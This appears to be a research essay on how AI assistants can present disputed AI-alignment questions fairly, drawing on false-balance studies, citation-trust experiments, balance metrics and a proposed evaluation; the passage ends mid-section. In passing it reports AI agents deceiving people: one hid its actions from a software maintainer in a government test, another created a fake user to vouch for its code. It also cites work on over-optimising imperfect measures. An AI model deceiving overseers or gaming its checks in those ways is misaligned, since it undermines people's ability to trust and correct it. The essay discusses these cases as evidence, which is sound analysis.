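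Weighting the positions by expert support avoids this problem, and it is what most readers need when researchers largely agree. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism shouldn't have to evaluate the studies. Most alignment questions, though, have no reliable weights, since the best-known surveys estimate the risk of catastrophe, not whether a training method will keep working. Weighting also puts new arguments at a disadvantage, because even a correct objection has few supporters at first.

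An assistant that organizes its answer by cruxes explains why informed people disagree and what might change their minds. For example, it could say that much depends on whether models that behave well where people can check their work will also behave well where people can't. The reader then knows which experiments would matter. But researchers seldom state their cruxes, so the assistant often has to infer them and may choose one that neither side accepts. A crux can also exclude people who reject the question. The crux in this example leaves out Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect people to have time to decide what to hand over to AI.

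One reason for an assistant to give its judgment is that a user who asks a direct question usually wants an answer. The judgment also affects which evidence the assistant selects, so stating it lets the reader allow for that influence. The main objection is that one model gives the same view to millions of people, who would normally get advice from many sources with different views, and models from different companies give much more similar estimates of extinction risk than researchers do. The model's maker may also have a stake in the answer. Labeling the judgment as the assistant's own helps, but the label is lost if someone copies only the conclusion into a memo.

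Declining to judge avoids steering people, and it makes sense where the assistant's maker has a conflict of interest. But it can also leave out known facts. An assistant that says only "I can't take a position on whether AI deceives people" omits that, in a government test, an agent hid its actions from a software maintainer. An assistant that refuses to answer also doesn't tell people that the evidence leaves the question unsettled, which is useful to know.

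For most alignment questions, it seems best to organize the answer around cruxes and apply the other policies to particular parts. The assistant should state plainly what both sides accept, then what they disagree about, and name people who hold each position. It should report the extent of agreement if somebody has measured it, and otherwise say that it is unknown. If the user asks for the assistant's own judgment, it can give one, labeled as such. How much risk society should accept is a question of values, so the assistant should set out the considerations and leave the decision to the user.

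### Standards from Wikipedia and climate science

For more than twenty years, Wikipedia's volunteer editors have been working out how to describe disputes. Under their neutrality policy, they should represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources. The opinions of the general public and of the editors don't affect how much weight a view gets. The policy includes a rough test from Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales. An editor should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works, and to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view that only a tiny minority holds generally doesn't belong in the main article on a subject.

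Alignment has almost no standard reference works, so an assistant can rarely cite one to show that a view has majority support. It can often show that a view is at least a significant minority position by naming prominent people who have defended it in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, for example, have publicly defended opposing views.

Under the policy, editors should also attribute opinions and seriously contested claims in the text itself, so that readers can see whose views they are without opening a footnote. But editors shouldn't present undisputed facts as opinions. "Geoffrey Hinton believes that companies train models on human ratings" would make an ordinary fact sound doubtful, so an assistant that attributed every sentence would create some false balance.

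Under another Wikipedia guideline, an editor who writes that most scientists hold a view needs a reliable source that says so directly, and can't infer it by counting individual papers. An assistant following this rule could not write "most researchers" just because seven of its ten passages agreed. The rule would not automatically exclude Moreau's invented remark, so an editor would also have to ask whether a loose comment in an interview is a reliable source for what a whole field thinks.

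The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, rates evidence and agreement separately, which the phrase "experts are confident" does not distinguish. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence. They express probability on a separate scale, where "likely" means at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent.

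Reporting agreement separately from evidence would be useful for alignment. If nearly all researchers expected a method to fail but no experiment had tested it, an assistant could report "high agreement, limited evidence." The IPCC guidance also warns authors that groups tend to converge on an expressed view and become overconfident in it. That could easily happen in a small field whose members read the same forums.

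An assistant that uses labels like the IPCC's should say that the rating is its own and describe the evidence behind it. Teams of specialists assign the IPCC's labels after reading the literature and responding to reviewers, whereas an assistant would assign them itself, often from a few passages. It should also give numbers where it has them. "Christiano put the risk at about 10 percent over the next year" is better than "Christiano considers it a serious possibility". In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues found that people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, and that adding the numerical ranges reduced the problem.

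### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on October 29, 2026, that organizes the document around five values. Two of them bear on disputed questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". That warning is a good reason for an assistant not to decide for its users how much AI risk is acceptable.

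TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported that an earlier version of the rulebook, from February 2025, had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". In that section, OpenAI asked the model to describe significant views fairly, explain how much support each has, and allocate attention accordingly. This is close to Wikipedia's rule on weight. Mowshowitz found the October 2026 version "philosophically and practically similar" to the one it replaced, so OpenAI probably still has much the same aim.

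Anthropic's published standard for political topics puts more emphasis on equal treatment. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was training Claude to treat competing political viewpoints with "equal depth". Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says answers on political topics should be "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced". Equal depth suits disputes over values, but it would produce false balance on a factual question where researchers split 96, 3 and 1 percent. Claude therefore has to work out which kind of question it is answering. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its general guidance for the model, mostly relies on this sort of judgment rather than fixed rules.

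These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is not necessarily how the models do behave. The tests of whether models favor their own makers are a reason to check the behavior separately, especially on questions about AI companies.

### When balance misleads

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from newspapers. Boykoff and Boykoff reported in 2004 on a sample of articles about global warming in leading US papers. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it, although scientists were far from evenly split between the two.

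Experiments suggest that this kind of coverage changes what readers believe. Dixon and Clarke (2013) gave people different versions of a news article about the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Those who read both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided, than those who read only that there is no link.

An assistant that writes "96 of 100 researchers agree" and then gives each side a paragraph may still leave readers with the wrong impression of how much researchers agree. Koehler (2016) tested something similar by showing all participants a complete count of how a panel of experts had split on various issues. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. They distinguished less clearly between issues with strong agreement and issues without it, and perceived less agreement overall, than participants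 who saw only the count. When experts agree this strongly, an assistant should report the numbers and also make the minority view much shorter.

Models may also present false balance when a user doubts a settled finding. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this in July 2026 by asking three small open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, varying only how skeptical the user sounded. Cheon measured the change by counting wording that asserted the consensus, hedged, or presented two balanced sides.

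None of the models shifted toward false balance. On climate change, Llama's rate of consensus-asserting wording nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, when the user was strongly skeptical. Qwen's rate rose less and its tone softened, while Mistral's rate hardly changed. Counting words is a crude way to measure a position, but a separate judge also found Llama's replies to the skeptical user more assertive in 63.6 percent of pairs, which is more than chance.

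Other results were less reassuring. Llama asserted the consensus slightly less when rebutting vaccine myths to a skeptical user. Cheon also ran conversations in which the user grew more skeptical over five turns. In those, Llama became less firm about established climate facts but firmer in correcting myths, while Qwen became less firm overall. Cheon used only a modest number of questions for this part. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger assistants may behave differently.

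The models in his test also answered without retrieved documents. An assistant that can search and is instructed to be balanced may be more likely to report a debate that doesn't exist, as the needless hedging in the CONFLICTS benchmark suggests.

### Separating the settled parts from the open ones

To avoid both false balance and false consensus, an assistant has to know which parts of a question are settled. A demonstration in physics shows that it can't learn this from its documents alone. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave a version of ChatGPT ten papers on the fine structure constant from viXra, an archive of mostly fringe physics. The constant governs the strength of electromagnetic forces, and physicists can measure it but can't derive it from theory. The researchers told the model to treat the papers as authoritative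 and not to compare them with mainstream work.

They then asked whether a deeper law could explain the constant. The physicist answered "we don't know yet". The altered chatbot answered yes and described how to derive the value, and two experts each rated its answer 1 out of 10. The result shows how easily a closed collection can make an open question look settled, but not how often an ordinary assistant would make this mistake, because the instructions told the model to trust the papers.

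Unmodified ChatGPT's answer was that nobody had explained the constant yet but that a deeper theory probably could. One expert rated this answer 6 out of 10 and the other rated it 10. Apparently even specialists disagree about how far an answer to an open question may lean toward one side.

A practical test for an alignment question is to break it into smaller claims and check whether informed people on different sides accept each one. In the dispute over training methods, researchers on both sides can accept Gao and colleagues' finding that optimizing too strongly for an imperfect measure can reduce real performance, and that a current agent created a fake user to vouch for its code. They disagree about whether better supervision will prevent such failures in much more capable systems. The assistant can state the experimental result and the incident as facts, but should present the prediction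 as disputed.

This test works only if the assistant searches widely enough to find people who might disagree. Before calling a question settled, it should look outside its usual collection for informed critics and consider their evidence as well as the fact that they object.

The assistant should keep each settled claim as narrow as the evidence for it. If it generalized from one agent's deception in one test to "AI systems deceive their users", it would replace a settled claim with a disputed one.

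### What readers do with citations

Readers seldom open the sources that an assistant cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a link inside Google's AI summary in 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. The typical summary was 67 words long, and most readers saw nothing more of the sources behind it.

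People don't check much more when they have a reason to. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 2026). The highest click rate was about 12 percent, for ChatGPT, yet the students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. In a UK survey, 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response (Reeves, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, 2026). The survey was for an association of online publishers, which has an interest in the subject. These figures measure different things, but they all suggest that most readers don't check.

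Citations raise people's trust in an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer. Answers had zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the citations were web addresses taken at random from other people's questions. Answers with citations got higher ratings, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

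Participants hovered over a citation to see its address for only 9.8 percent of the answers with citations. When they had checked an answer's random citations, they trusted it no more than an answer without citations. Checking may therefore have removed the undeserved trust, although people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it.

In a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and jobs replaced by AI. Reference links increased trust by about the same amount whether they were valid or invented and broken. Invented references may look more plausible than addresses about an unrelated subject, which could explain why Ding and colleagues did find a difference.

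How often an assistant cites sources isn't a good guide to its accuracy either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7 percent of its answers, but had the third-highest accuracy at 93.7 percent. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8 percent of its answers and ranked fifth at 85.0 percent.

Few people follow links, so an assistant should include what readers need to know about a source in the sentence itself. For a disputed view, that means who holds it, what their job is, and when they said it. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports that trust in the answer exceeded 90 percent when people in the UK survey completely trusted the cited news brand, compared with around 10 percent when they completely distrusted it and around 25 percent when they had no feeling either way.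 Most readers will have no feeling about Geoffrey Irving, so his name alone won't help them much, but a few words about his job would give them something to judge by.

It is less clear how much readers gain from a statement about agreement. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Half the answers were wrong, including one with a starting dose five times too high. Many came with a signal of high or low confidence, sometimes a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". People rated answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those with a low-confidence signal 3.62. Ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by about the same small amount.

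The experiment measured whether people thought the answer was accurate, not how much agreement they thought there was. A sentence about agreement could inform readers of a dispute without changing how accurate they think the answer is. In the same paper's interviews, eight people interpreted "confidence" in conflicting ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as a sign that the AI had already checked it. Li and Aral found that highlighting text to show the AI's certainty reduced trust even when the certainty was high. A sentence such as "Forty of the hundred researchers surveyed expect the method to fail" is safer than a color or the words "medium confidence" because it leaves less doubt about its meaning.

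In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), how citations were displayed affected people's attitudes to a topic more than it affected how credible they found the answers. A permanently visible sidebar of sources increased their agreement with claims about the topic. On a disputed question, a sidebar filled with one side's sources might persuade people in the same way.

Other designs make checking easier. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes citations that readers can expand in place to see an excerpt from the cited source, then evidence from the works that excerpt cites. People who used them in a laboratory study wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims. These citations could take a reader from Okafor's paraphrase of Lindqvist to what Lindqvist wrote.

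### A poor answer and a better one

Suppose that a user asks, "Will today's alignment methods work on systems smarter than us?" The following answer is invented, but each of its claims about researchers could come from a real source:

> Probably not. Researchers agree that current methods are a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". Paul Christiano predicts that AI will probably kill most of us, and Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk above 50 percent. Optimists disagree, pointing out that AI companies can now look inside their models to catch unsafe behavior. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

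A better answer would be:

> Nobody knows yet, and nobody has measured how many researchers hold each view. Current methods rely on imperfect measures of good behavior, such as human ratings. In a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, optimizing too strongly for an imperfect measure made real performance worse. Researchers disagree about whether better supervision can prevent this in AI that is smarter than its supervisors. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) called aligning such AI "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions." Geoffrey Irving (Resolution), who works on using AI systems to help people supervise AI, strongly disagreed. According to a November 2026 interview summary, Paul Christiano (OpenAI Foundation board) expects better graders to help for a few model generations but gives no current approach better than even odds of controlling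 superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Princeton) argued in 2025 that slow adoption will give people time to decide what to hand over to AI.

The table explains the changes.

| Poor answer | Better answer | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably not" | "Nobody knows yet" | The first is a forecast that the answer presents as its finding, without saying whose forecast it is. |
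| "Researchers agree" | Says that nobody has measured the extent of agreement | The "band-aid" phrase came from a report about two speakers, Christiano and Hinton, not from a survey of the field. |
| Christiano predicts that AI will probably kill most of us | Gives his view of current methods | His quoted remarks don't support this, and it answers a different question. |
| Hinton puts the risk above 50 percent | Leaves this out | The figure dates from April 2024, and it estimates the overall risk rather than whether a method will work. |
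| "Optimists disagree" | Names Irving and says what he works on | An unnamed group gives the reader nobody to look up and no reason for the view. |
| Companies can look inside models to catch unsafe behavior | Leaves this out | Anthropic's own team says its tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense. |
| "The truth probably lies somewhere in between" | States what researchers disagree about | No source argues for a compromise, and the sentence gives no reason to expect one. |
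| Doesn't mention any experiment | Describes the 2023 result | Both sides can accept it, and it helps the reader understand the dispute. |

The better answer also keeps Yudkowsky's "kind of", which a summary could easily drop, and mentions Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board because readers may want to consider it. Each name should link to the person's own words where possible, which for Christiano means the interview rather than the summary.

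The answer still has weaknesses. Four bullet points of similar length may suggest four equally large groups, and Koehler's results give reason to doubt that the opening sentence fully prevents that impression. The answer's description of the disagreement is also an inference from what these people have said, and Yudkowsky might describe the problem differently. If the user asks what the assistant thinks, it can say which argument it finds stronger and why, label this as its own judgment, and mention that the company that trained it has an interest in the answer.

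## Measuring balance and attribution on alignment questions

Comparing several assistants across a hundred questions requires a measure, and researchers have developed several for balance on political questions. None of them tests whether an answer attributes a view to the right person, and most suit disputes over values better than disputes over what AI systems will do.

### Do people find their own view in the answer?

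*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured balance by asking people whether an answer represented their view. Its measure, OvertonScore, is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable.

They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person received three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and work. For each question, participants wrote down their own view and voted on other participants' statements. They also rated answers from eight models on how well each answer represented their view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Software then grouped people who had voted alike. A group counts as covered if its members' average rating is at least 4, so for one answer

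coverage = (groups with an average rating of at least 4) / (all groups)

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all the questions.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that satisfied exactly one group on every question would have scored 0.17, which implies about six groups per question, so a typical answer satisfied two or three. When a group counted as covered if any of the models satisfied it, the score was still only 0.69.

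A weighted version counts each group by its share of participants. On gun control, the participants formed six groups. Suppose an answer represents only those who want stricter laws (61 percent) and those with a particular mixed view (5 percent). It scores 2/6, or 0.33, on the ordinary version and 0.66 on the weighted one. An answer scores higher on the weighted version for including common views, but not for telling the reader how common they are.

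An answer can score low without leaving out any view. Someone whose position gets one fair sentence out of six may well give the answer a 3, because most of it represents other people's views. If every group did this, a complete and accurate list of positions would score zero.

An answer may also seem neutral without covering the range of views, if it gives only a bland, centrist one. People rated seven of the same models for political slant in an earlier study, and the models that seemed more neutral tended to have lower OvertonScores (a correlation of −0.41). But seven models are too few to establish a pattern, and the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50.

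### Coverage and validity

A simpler method compares the answer with a reference list of positions. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, pair coverage with a second measure, validity:

coverage = (listed positions that the answer states) / (all listed positions)

validity = (listed positions that the answer states) / (all positions that the answer states)

Suppose the list has five positions and an answer gives four, three of which are on the list. The answer's coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, and its validity is 3/4, or 0.75. Both measures are necessary because an assistant can raise its coverage just by giving more positions. If it gave fifteen positions, including all five on the list, its coverage would be 1.0 but its validity would fall to 0.33.

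Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, saw a similar effect when they trained small models with a reward for covering a list of perspectives on everyday moral questions. When coverage was the only reward for content, the answers kept growing longer. Adding a smaller reward for making each perspective distinct kept the length stable without reducing coverage.

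They also had to stop one position from counting several times. If an answer says that AI systems can help people check difficult work, then rephrases the point, a poorly designed matching program may count two positions. Fu and colleagues' program paired each stated position with at most one listed position, and only if each was the other's closest match. After further training on similar examples, it matched every position correctly in 94 percent of test cases, compared with 82 percent for the best of four small language models. But people had written the test sentences as paraphrases of the listed positions, and real answers are harder to match.

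Covering a topic is easier than covering the positions people take on it. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), models wrote reviews in the voices of different imagined people. Gemini 2.5 touched on 98 percent of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the reviewers' perspectives on those topics. Similarly, an answer can mention interpretability without stating a position on it, such as that partial tools will catch most dangerous behavior, or that they won't.

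Both formulas depend on the quality of the list. A fringe view on the list lowers the score of every answer that sensibly leaves it out, and an assistant that finds a serious position missing from the list gets a lower validity score. People should therefore review unmatched positions by hand and add any that an informed person has publicly defended.

### Do opposing groups both approve?

An answer can state every side's position and still annoy half its readers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one that opposing groups approve of both highly and equally. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval, from 0 to 1. The researchers first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|.

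They tested the definition on 20 US policy issues, such as abortion and school vouchers, using questions adapted from Reddit. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions and rated answers without knowing which model had written them. This table gives the average approval for some of the answers:

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
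| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, one short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's usual answers received almost equal approval from both sides, but not especially high approval, which is why the definition requires both. The two-paragraph answer met the definition best on 60 percent of the issues. On average, each side liked this answer only slightly less than one that argued purely for its own view, but the gap was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservative approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one.

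Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values and have two known sides. Some participants still complained of false balance, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". Alignment debates have no agreed list of sides, and people who reject the question may not belong to any side.

Two rival camps might also both approve of an inaccurate answer, such as one that exaggerates how many researchers agree with each of them. Stray and colleagues suggest that having to satisfy opponents will encourage factual answers, but they haven't tested this. Asking both sides whether an answer is fair could be a useful test on alignment questions, provided that somebody else checks the facts.

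### Paired prompts

AI companies mostly test balance by asking about the same topic from opposite sides and comparing the answers. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives an example from Anthropic's test, which asks a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens health care, then that it weakens it. A model does badly if it writes three solid paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test also scores whether answers acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses. It uses 1,350 paired prompts, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*.

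Fortune reported November 2025 even-handedness scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of these scores are so close to the maximum that the test can identify a bad model but is little help in determining which of the others is best.

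A high score also doesn't guarantee that both sides will like a model's ordinary answers. Stray and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, from the same generation as Sonnet 4.6, was somewhat more popular with liberals. The two results are compatible because a model can argue equally well for either side on request and still lean one way when asked an ordinary question. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic acknowledged there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

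OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased, on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
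- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully without being asked to
- refusing without a good reason

GPT-4o scored 0.107 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than these older models. Answers were close to objective when the question was neutral or slightly slanted, and moderately biased when it was emotionally charged. Even OpenAI's own reference answers did not score zero, so part of each score reflects the grader's strictness. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and code, so it doesn't measure how often political answers are biased.

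OpenAI excluded answers that used web search because retrieval and source selection involve separate systems. Those systems can leave out a position before a retrieval assistant starts writing its answer.

A more basic limitation of paired prompts is that they only compare answers with each other. If both answers leave out the view that it is too early to tell, the pair still looks even. Paired prompts also reward false balance on settled questions.

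Prompts that reveal a user's belief can show whether an assistant tells people what they want to hear. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with claims from real online discussions and found that the models covered fewer of those claims once the user had revealed a belief. A test with only neutral questions would have missed this drop.

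### How reliable are model judges of balance?

Most of these tests can run at scale only with a model judge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how each participant would rate an answer, based on the participant's written view and ratings of other answers. They report that the judge's OvertonScores had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, where 1 means identical rankings.

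That figure makes the judge look better than it is. Each comparison replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept them for the other seven, so most of the ranking could not change. Ranking all eight models by the judge's published scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. The judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh. On individual ratings, the judge's average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 when each rating was predicted by averaging the same person's ratings of the other answers.

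Even an accurate judge can be given the wrong question. The original prompt asks whether one user would feel that the whole answer represents them, and Fu and colleagues noticed that this often favors answers that take one stance. They give no figure for the effect, but Stray and colleagues' results suggest that people react the same way, since each side gave its highest approval to answers that argued only for its view. Fu and colleagues changed the prompt to ask whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's. This question is better for measuring coverage, but they were training models to write many-sided answers, so the change probably also helped their own results. They present the new version as an adjusted test rather than a replacement.

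Small details of a judge's instructions can greatly change its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a judge sample gradings to learn from, then compared its verdicts with people's on answers to questions about videos. The judge accepted about as many answers as people did when at most half the samples were acceptances. When most of the samples were acceptances, it accepted 86.0 percent of answers in one dataset, while people accepted 56.5 percent. Similarly, a judge shown too many examples in which a position is present might find positions that an answer never states.

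Judges can also respond to how an answer looks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews studies in which model judges preferred longer answers, preferred answers in a certain position, and gave credit for fake references and rich formatting. These biases matter for retrieval assistants, whose answers are often long and full of links. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a bias toward length in three judges but not in a fourth. It warns that checking only how often a judge agrees with people can hide such biases.

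Graders that agree on most answers may still apply different standards of balance. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts from its paired test, GPT-5 and the original grader differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

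*Poli-Bias* (2026) took more precautions than most studies. It gave models the same scenario about an international conflict twice, with the countries swapped, and used a Claude model to judge models from other developers. A second judge from another developer regraded every pair, and two people graded 50 pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The study also hid the countries' names from the judge to see whether its own preferences affected the scores, and found little effect. The two judges ranked the models consistently, and the Claude judge agreed reasonably well with the people.

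### A test for alignment questions

Nobody appears to have used all of these methods together to test retrieval assistants' balance and attribution on alignment questions, so the design below is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts on other subjects.

| Step | What researchers have tried | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Choose disputed questions and settled controls | Cattan and colleagues mixed contested and undisputed queries | Controls about AI alignment |
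| Build a dated list of positions | Poole-Dayan and colleagues grouped members of the public by their votes | Researchers from rival camps write the list and date each position |
| Ask neutrally and with opposite slants | OpenAI varied the slant of political questions | Slants toward and away from worry about AI |
| Have people grade accounts of their own views | Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people whether an answer represented them | Named researchers check what the answer says about them |
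| Score support, attribution, coverage and weight separately | Separate studies have measured support and coverage | All four scores for the same answers |
| Check the model judges | *Poli-Bias* used two judges and a blind human check | Checks on whether judges recognize alignment positions |

A reasonable test set would start with 100 disputed questions and 30 settled ones. The disputed questions should cover forecasts, training methods, interpretability and whether loss of control is the right worry, and should be worded the way users would ask them. The settled ones could include "Can optimizing too strongly for an imperfect measure make real performance worse?" and "Has an AI agent ever deceived a person during a safety test?" Without settled questions, an assistant could score well by describing every question as a debate.

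To build the list of positions, the organizers could recruit about 40 researchers. The group should include people who think a catastrophe is likely, people who expect current methods to hold up with help, critics of the loss-of-control frame, and machine learning researchers who don't work on alignment. Each researcher would write short answers to the questions they know about and vote on the others' answers. An editor would then merge duplicates and record, for each position, someone who holds it, a public statement of it and the date. The organizers should fix the list just before the assistants answer and revise it before any later round.

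The researchers will sometimes disagree about whether two statements express the same position, and the choice affects the scores. An answer that states three of five positions has a coverage of 0.6. If the editor merges the two it omitted, its coverage rises to 0.75, although the answer hasn't changed. Where the researchers can't agree, the organizers should publish both versions of the list and both scores. Forty volunteers can show which positions exist, but not how common each one is.

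**Evaluators should ask each question three ways.** The neutral version might be "Will training on human ratings keep much more capable systems under control?" The two slanted versions would ask the same question but open with "I'm convinced that AI will escape our control" or "I think the worry about AI is overblown". They should not ask for one side's reasons, because an assistant that gave only those reasons would be doing what the user asked.

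Coverage alone may not reveal a slant. Suppose the list has five positions, A to E. The assistant tells the worried user about A, B and C, and the skeptical user about B, C and D. Both answers have a coverage of 0.6, but only two of the four positions mentioned appear in both, an overlap of 50 percent. The organizers should report this overlap and save each answer with its sources.

Researchers could check how the answers describe their views. Each researcher would see the sentences about their own view, with enough context to understand them but without the assistant's name. They would mark each description as accurate now, accurate only for an earlier date, or never accurate, and flag loaded wording. One participant in Stray and colleagues' study objected to a Claude answer that called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". Such wording could disparage one position even in an answer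 that covers them all.

Some researchers dislike any summary of their work, so the organizers should mix in descriptions by a well-informed human writer for comparison. They should also check researchers' verdicts against the public record, because a researcher may be tempted to deny an embarrassing old prediction. An assistant that reports such a prediction with the correct date should get credit.

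This step takes a lot of work. Four assistants answering 100 questions in three versions would produce 1,200 answers. If each answer described four people, there would be 4,800 descriptions, and many would probably be about the same few famous researchers. Each person could check a random sample of 30, which would take about an hour at two minutes per description. For people who don't take part, trained graders could compare the descriptions with what those people have written or said.

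Evaluations should score the four requirements separately, because an average would hide the difference between an assistant that cites well but omits most positions and one that covers every position but cites poorly.

- **Support** is the share of factual sentences that the answer's sources support, with citation accuracy reported beside it.
- **Attribution** is the share of descriptions of named people that are accurate for the date the answer gives or implies. The organizers should also report how many disputed claims have no named holder, or an assistant could get a perfect score by naming nobody.
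- **Coverage** is measured against the researchers' list, with validity reported beside it.
- **Weight** depends on what is known. If nobody has measured agreement, the answer should say so. On a settled control, it should state the answer plainly without inventing a debate. If a good survey exists, graders can measure how far the answer's account is from the survey's.

Wu and Bodhwani explain why a model's report can be close to a survey's results and still have a serious omission. If people split 70, 20 and 10 percent and a model reports 70, 30 and 0, only 10 percentage points are misplaced, but the model has left out a view held by one person in ten. They also show that an overall figure can be correct when the figures for its parts are wrong. If 80 percent of alignment researchers and 20 percent of conference authors expect a method to fail, an assistant that reversed those figures would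 still get the average of the two groups right, so graders should compare each group separately.

It would also be worth showing ordinary readers a sample of answers and asking how many researchers out of 100 they think hold each position. Their estimates would show whether readers get the right impression when an answer correctly states how much researchers agree but then gives each position an equally long paragraph.

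Model judges could match positions and make a first check of citations. At least three judges from different developers should assess each item, and no judge should grade an assistant built on its own developer's models. The organizers should remove formatting before judges assess coverage, give the judges equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and require them to quote the words that state each position.

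Two people should then grade a random sample of at least 200 of the cases the judges decided, without seeing the judges' verdicts. If the judges are wrong about 10 percent of the time, a sample of 200 measures their error rate to within about 4 percentage points. The sample should include plenty of less familiar positions, which judges are more likely to miss.

A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Three independent judges that are each wrong 10 percent of the time would produce a wrong majority 2.8 percent of the time. If all three fail on the same unfamiliar positions, the error rate stays at 10 percent. Kauk found that models from different developers agree closely about AI risk, so they seem likely to share some errors. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also uses a majority vote, but has the judges flag four kinds of bias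 separately, including loaded framing and omitted arguments. Separate flags would make it easier to see which mistakes the judges share.

### How much 100 questions can show

If an assistant passes a share p of n independent questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

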